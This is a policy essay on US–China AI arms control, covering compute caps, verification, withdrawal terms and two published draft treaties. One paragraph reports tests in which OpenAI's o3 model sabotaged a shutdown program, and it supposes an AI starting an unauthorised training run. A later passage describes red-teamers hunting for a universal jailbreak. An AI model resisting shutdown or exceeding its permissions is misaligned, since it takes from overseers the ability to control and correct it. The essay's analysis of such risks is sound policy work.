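Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies comply, while China's leaders make sure Chinese companies do not. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control. They also think China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else down.

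The same cap could affect countries differently. If negotiators set it above China's current level but below that of the United States, it would at first restrain only American companies. Secret cheating is also a bigger worry with AI than in most of the earlier cases. Russia and India announced that they were suspending the CFE and Indus treaties, whereas a government that secretly trained a more powerful model would gain most if its rival kept to the cap. Verification would therefore matter more for AI than it did for those treaties.

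The claim that the United States would reliably comply is weaker, since the country blocked the WTO ruling against its own clean energy tax credits. Dodge and Hochberg also offer no direct evidence that China plans to cheat on an AI treaty. They infer it from China's conduct in trade and from how other countries behaved under arms control agreements.

They would rather have the United States deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise without seeking its agreement. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that inspectors could never verify a limit on computing. They accept that Chinese buyers already get around the controls through smuggling and rented data centres. But if American officials can trace chips well enough to keep them out of China, the records they use could also help inspectors find large data centres. Tracing a chip is easier than proving what its owner used it for,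 so better records would solve only part of the verification problem.

### Why a limit might last

Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works best when a weapon has little military value, the rule is clear, few countries need to agree and each can check on the others. AI's high military value makes it harder to control. They also think AI is too widely available for a general ban, but their article is about military uses, which many countries can develop. Very few companies can afford the largest training runs, and most of them are in the United States or China. A numerical limit on training runs would also be a clearer rule than a ban on "military AI".

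Advanced chip production is even more concentrated. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, so in principle governments could track new supplies at a few factories. This advantage may not last. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says China's priority is to free itself from American technology within two to three years, according to NDTV Profit, whereas Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. The concentration also makes the treaty depend on an island that the United States and China might fight over.

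Both governments may also fear losing control of AI. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same month that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. If a government thinks a very large training run could endanger its own country, it gives up less by obeying the cap. In the payoff model, this makes cheating less attractive, even between governments that distrust each other.

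It is unclear whether either government is frightened enough. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", though he also said it needed watching. Even a leader who worries about losing control of AI can worry more about falling behind.

The history of verification suggests that fear alone may not be enough. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The paper concludes that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. A serious AI accident might make both governments feel vulnerable, but it could also reduce trust if each blamed the other.

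### Is arms control a fair comparison?

Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that a treaty can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could count. This is a good objection to limits on what models can do, but a compute cap limits the machines and electricity that go into training. Arms control has often used such substitutes. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles because that was easier to verify than limiting only the missiles with nuclear warheads. However, the amount of computation becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as efficiency improves, which weakens a compute cap.

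The comparison is less convincing on compliance because governments control their own missiles, while private companies develop most advanced AI. A government that signed a compute cap would have to pass laws and supervise companies that might understand their systems better than its officials did. A company could also exceed the cap without its government knowing, and even an accidental violation can end mutual restraint. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began the Blitz.

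AI also has far more civilian value than missiles. Destroying 400 missiles takes nothing away from a state's hospitals or businesses, but a cap on training could delay useful medical and scientific tools. Companies would have a strong reason to oppose the cap because they would lose sales.

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can last even when private companies make the restricted product for civilian uses, as they did with CFCs. But companies found substitutes that made compliance cheaper and also protected the ozone layer. In AI, the closest thing to a substitute for computation is more efficient training methods. These would make a cap on computation easier to obey, but companies could still build the dangerous systems the cap was meant to prevent.

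Unlike missiles, AI systems might also break a limit themselves. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. These were artificial tests, and interfering with a shutdown is very different from starting a large training run. But if a more capable system ever started such a run without permission, its government could truthfully deny having ordered it, and the other parties would have little way of knowing whether the denial was true.

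## Which treaty terms would keep an AI agreement from becoming empty?

The simple compute cap described above could fail because of a dispute over chips, delay in the Senate, a sudden exit or better training methods. Two published proposals contain terms that might prevent some of these failures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would last indefinitely and be very hard to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a treaty that would run for five years at first and be easier to leave.

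### A treaty that is hard to leave

Scher and colleagues fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the cap in the earlier example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners must use a declared facility to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

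A technical body runs the treaty from day to day. An Executive Council oversees it and at first has only two members, the United States and China. The technical body can test models trained within the limits to see how capable they are becoming. If waiting would be dangerous, its director-general can change the thresholds at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto it. The Council can also amend the main text for every party if both members agree, and it must hold a review conference every three years.

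A state can leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or move them abroad to a place the Council approves. After it leaves, the members may still take *protective actions* if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, which the drafters describe as a last resort.

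### A treaty that expires

Finke also starts from a compute cap, and assumes that NATO's members and China sign it while a less advanced country stays outside. He focuses mainly on how the parties would decide to raise the cap or end it, and he calls a test for doing so a *relaxation condition*. None of the older weapons and environmental treaties he surveyed contained a specific test for ending the whole agreement.

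He judges relaxation conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* means that the condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its wording but not its purpose. *Preservation of sovereignty* means that a state has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI. *Verifiability* means that everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition, and *precedent* means that something similar has worked before. He ranks the criteria in that order, on the assumption that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared AI less would probably care more about sovereignty.

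| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

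Progress in preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but nobody knows how to specify it in writing. He cites a safety test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. No one found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If governments had raised a cap after the first test, they would have learned of their mistake within a week.

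The absence of incidents is easier to measure but also easier to manipulate, since anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. It also provides little evidence about the larger models that the cap prevented.

Finke proposes setting the limits now and writing the conditions for lifting them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would need to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

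He derives his four months' notice for withdrawal from the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took around four months. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap, it would still need to build a data centre for them. Parties that can leave within four months would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider is ready. A longer notice period could let the outsider overtake them. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

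This calculation protects a state that leaves because of an outsider much more than it protects the parties that remain. A large power that left would already have its data centres, and in the earlier example it could finish a run ten times the cap 58 days after its notice expired. The construction time could also shrink if better methods made smaller data centres dangerous. Finke says he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing advanced AI.

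### What each term would fix, and at what price

| Term | Failure it addresses | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | Better methods outrun the limit | Model tests, and a conference every three years | New conditions by the end of year five |
| Amendment without unanimity | One party blocks an update | The United States and China decide for all | A chosen group of parties could decide |
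| Expiry and renewal | The treaty outlives its purpose | None | Five years, then perhaps two more |
| Graduated responses | Small breaches go unpunished | From extra monitoring to protective action | Mainly damage to reputation |
| Separation from other disputes | Linkage | A special arrangement for Taiwan | Not addressed in detail |
| Entry into force with few parties | Missing ratifications | Led by the United States and China | NATO members and China |
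| Continuous verification | Secret cheating | Monitored data centres | Left to other work |
| Shared control of hardware | Sudden exit | Suggested, but not in the draft | Hoped for, but not assumed |

Three years between review conferences is a long time for a limit on AI. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, 16 H100s outside any declared facility could complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week, so a run of 10²⁴ would take nearly two years. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could match the original 10²⁴ run in about four weeks. The draft depends on its research ban and emergency powers to prevent this. But frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan and gives governments more chances to reopen the bargain. Governments may also ignore the schedule. New climate plans under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025,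 but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

Letting a small group amend the treaty would avoid the long wait for ratifications that delayed the Kyoto amendment. But states outside the group would have to accept changes they had not approved, which may discourage them from joining. The United States and China would also each have a veto, so China could refuse to lower the threshold until the United States relaxed its chip controls. The treaty could let members outvote either country, as the Montreal Protocol does for adjustments, but the outvoted country would probably leave.

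The parties could weaken these vetoes by changing what happens when they disagree. In the draft, an emergency reduction lapses after thirty days, so a veto restores the old, looser threshold. The treaty could instead lower the threshold by a fixed percentage each year unless both governments agreed to stop, so that a veto would keep the limit tightening. However, the threshold might fall faster than methods improved and ban harmless work, which would give both governments a reason to leave.

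An expiry date prevents the treaty from staying in force for decades after everyone has stopped carrying it out. It also makes joining less risky for a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is. But companies that expected the cap on training to end would prepare larger runs in its last year, and Finke points out that they would know when to lobby against renewal. New START's limits lapsed with the treaty when the United States and Russia could not agree on a replacement.

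Graduated responses let the other parties respond to a small breach without ending the treaty. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The responses would therefore work best against smaller countries. Against the two that matter most, the other parties could only apply ordinary diplomatic pressure or attack a nuclear power's data centres, and few governments would believe a threat to attack.

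A treaty could state that disputes over trade or territory do not excuse a party from complying with it. The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has a strong version of this rule: a state that is fighting a war when its withdrawal would take effect stays bound until the war ends. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, so the rule is untested where it would matter most. The Indus case also suggests that such a clause would help a party win a legal argument but would not make the other side comply.

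An AI treaty may work better if its terms cover part of the outside dispute. Scher and colleagues would reserve all but small-scale access to AI chips for members, making that access a benefit of the treaty and less of a separate dispute. The United States would have to give up some of its current leverage over China. For Taiwan, they suggest copying its arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could let inspectors visit its chip factories without anyone having to settle Taiwan's status.

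If a treaty took effect once the United States and China had ratified it, other countries could not hold it up by refusing to ratify, as they have with the nuclear test ban. But those countries would remain free to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

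Continuous verification has worked before. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and recommends constant monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, backed by site visits. An unusual reading would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments tend not to demand inspections of a state that has a powerful protector. Automatic inspections would fix a weakness in Scher and colleagues' draft, which lets the United States or China veto a special inspection of its own territory.

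Inspectors for an AI agreement would be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules would also need constant revision as the technology changed.

Governments might fear what inspectors could learn. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), an article on lasting arms control, discusses a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified, in which inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to give the other side a military advantage. The problem could be severe for AI, because Scher and colleagues' draft gives inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for any large training run, and an inspector could remember a clever training method and bring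 it back to their own country.

Shared control of hardware is the most direct safeguard against a state suddenly leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large groups of chips. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Governments could also place important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. A state that withdrew would then lose much of its ability to start a large training run.

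But shared control would give each country much more leverage in unrelated disputes. If Washington approved arms sales to Taiwan, Beijing could threaten to switch off American data centres that hospitals and banks relied on. Hackers might also find a way to use the switch. Licences that lapse gradually seem safer, since they leave time to negotiate, but governments would still have to trust hardware that another country had helped to design.

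### Costly exit and honest exit

A treaty that is hard to leave may keep states as members even after they stop complying with it. In the earlier payoff model, raising the penalty for leaving from 7 to 20 doesn't change what the state does, because it already does best by staying in without complying.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of five powers, and none of them could end it for about fourteen years. Finke considers it a relative success but also notes that several parties broke it in spirit or outright. The treaty had no inspectors, so preventing the parties from ending it did not ensure that they kept to the limits.

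Easy exit doesn't guarantee honesty either. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, lets a state leave on three months' notice and has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union stayed in it while running a secret biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A government that can cheat in secret has little reason to leave, because leaving would warn the others and might lead them to start programmes of their own.

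An easy exit from a treaty is more useful when cheating would be visible. A government that has changed its mind can then leave openly, so the remaining members are mostly governments that still intend to follow the treaty. But an easy exit also makes the treaty more fragile, because a party that expects another to leave has a reason to leave first.

The terms in Scher and colleagues' draft avoid some of this fragility, but a state that wanted to train a larger model would gain nothing by giving notice of withdrawal, since it would then have to surrender the chips it needed. It would do better to cheat, or to expel the inspectors and keep its chips. The hardware rule would therefore mostly bind states that didn't plan to use their chips. It might still be useful, because a refusal to surrender the chips would be clear evidence of bad faith, and the other parties would know to respond.

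The drafters concede that exit barriers are difficult in practice, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of them has said that the group has no particular expertise in withdrawal terms, has little confidence in the ones it chose and expects governments to negotiate them heavily. The same drafter replies to critics that the exit clause matters less than the benefits of membership. Members could use AI chips to run existing models, while non-members would have trouble getting chips and might have their AI projects disrupted.

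That reply is convincing for a country that imports its chips and has no powerful ally. It is weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and it will become weaker for China if Chinese factories catch up. It also assumes that world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. Exit terms matter less if they are, and a strict clause may not keep their countries in the agreement if they stop worrying.

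A possible compromise is to end the limits and the inspections at different times. A state could leave the cap on a few months' notice but would have to keep declaring its data centres and admitting inspectors for another year. It could then leave openly, and the others could check whether it was training a larger model before they responded. It might still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did, but the others could refuse to keep supplying chips unless it let the inspections continue.

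### Could a political commitment outlast a treaty?

Two governments could revise a political commitment in an afternoon, whereas a treaty amendment might wait years for ratification. With a political commitment, they could lower a compute cap every few months as methods improved, without seeking the US Senate's consent each time. *The Irreversibility Paradox* gives some support for this flexibility. It compares six arms control arrangements and concludes, somewhat to its authors' surprise, that the more flexible ones were more resilient. Two of the six were not treaties: the Iran nuclear deal and the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, in which American and Russian leaders announced matching cuts in short-range nuclear weapons in the early 1990s.

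Six cases chosen for their variety can't establish a general rule, and the United States left the Iran deal within three years. Governments may also choose flexible arrangements when they already agree, in which case their existing consensus, not the flexibility, explains the resilience. Arrangements that are easy to revise are also easy for a new leader to cancel entirely. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a purely domestic measure, and his successor rescinded it in 2025.

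Voluntary reporting tends to be patchy too. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their research centres and disease outbreaks, though the reports have little legal force. Only 35 states submitted them in 2003. A record 98 did so in 2022, little more than half of the 185 members.

A political commitment could outlast a treaty if both governments wanted restraint anyway and could watch each other closely, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for several years under SALT II. But it is a poor basis for inspecting private data centres, because officials need legal authority to enter them and to stop a company's training run. Congress could provide that authority through an ordinary law, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The two governments could then set the numerical limit in a political commitment and revise it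 often.

Scher and colleagues also describe a path that starts with political commitments. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would test their verification methods before any binding limit took effect. These steps would give each side evidence of the other's reliability at little risk. The disadvantage is that they take time, and the drafters expect chips to spread and become harder to track while governments build trust.

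### Does design matter at all?

There is little direct evidence that treaty design matters. The null result that Andersson Sundén and colleagues reported concerns only ratification. The York University review, whose findings favoured enforcement, covered few agreements that resemble a compute cap.

In a master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) examined 29 arms control agreements that had entered into force to see which features were associated with lasting more than 24 years. Long-lived agreements tended to have at least one nuclear-armed member. Having a body to settle disputes was also associated with a long life and, more surprisingly, having no verification system was too. Budlong suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification, beyond which more does harm.

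A simpler explanation is that governments have little reason to leave a treaty that never checks on them. As she says, Budlong measured how long agreements lasted, not whether states complied. By her measure, the Biological Weapons Convention would count as a success even while the Soviet Union ran its secret weapons programme. Many of the exceptions to her pattern were also too recent to have reached 24 years. Her result is a useful warning against judging an AI treaty by its age, but a poor reason to leave out inspections.

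The better evidence comes from comparing particular clauses, such as those that let governments adjust the Montreal Protocol quickly and those that made the Kyoto Protocol slow to amend. Substitutes for CFCs explain part of the difference, but the adjustment rule explains why governments that wanted a tighter limit could get one quickly.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that an agreement on AI would depend above all on whether anyone at home is willing to give something up to keep it. Some treaty terms could help create such supporters. If companies could buy chips and sell AI services across borders only while their country remained in good standing, they would lose business when their government stopped meeting its obligations, and they would have a reason to lobby it to let inspectors back in.
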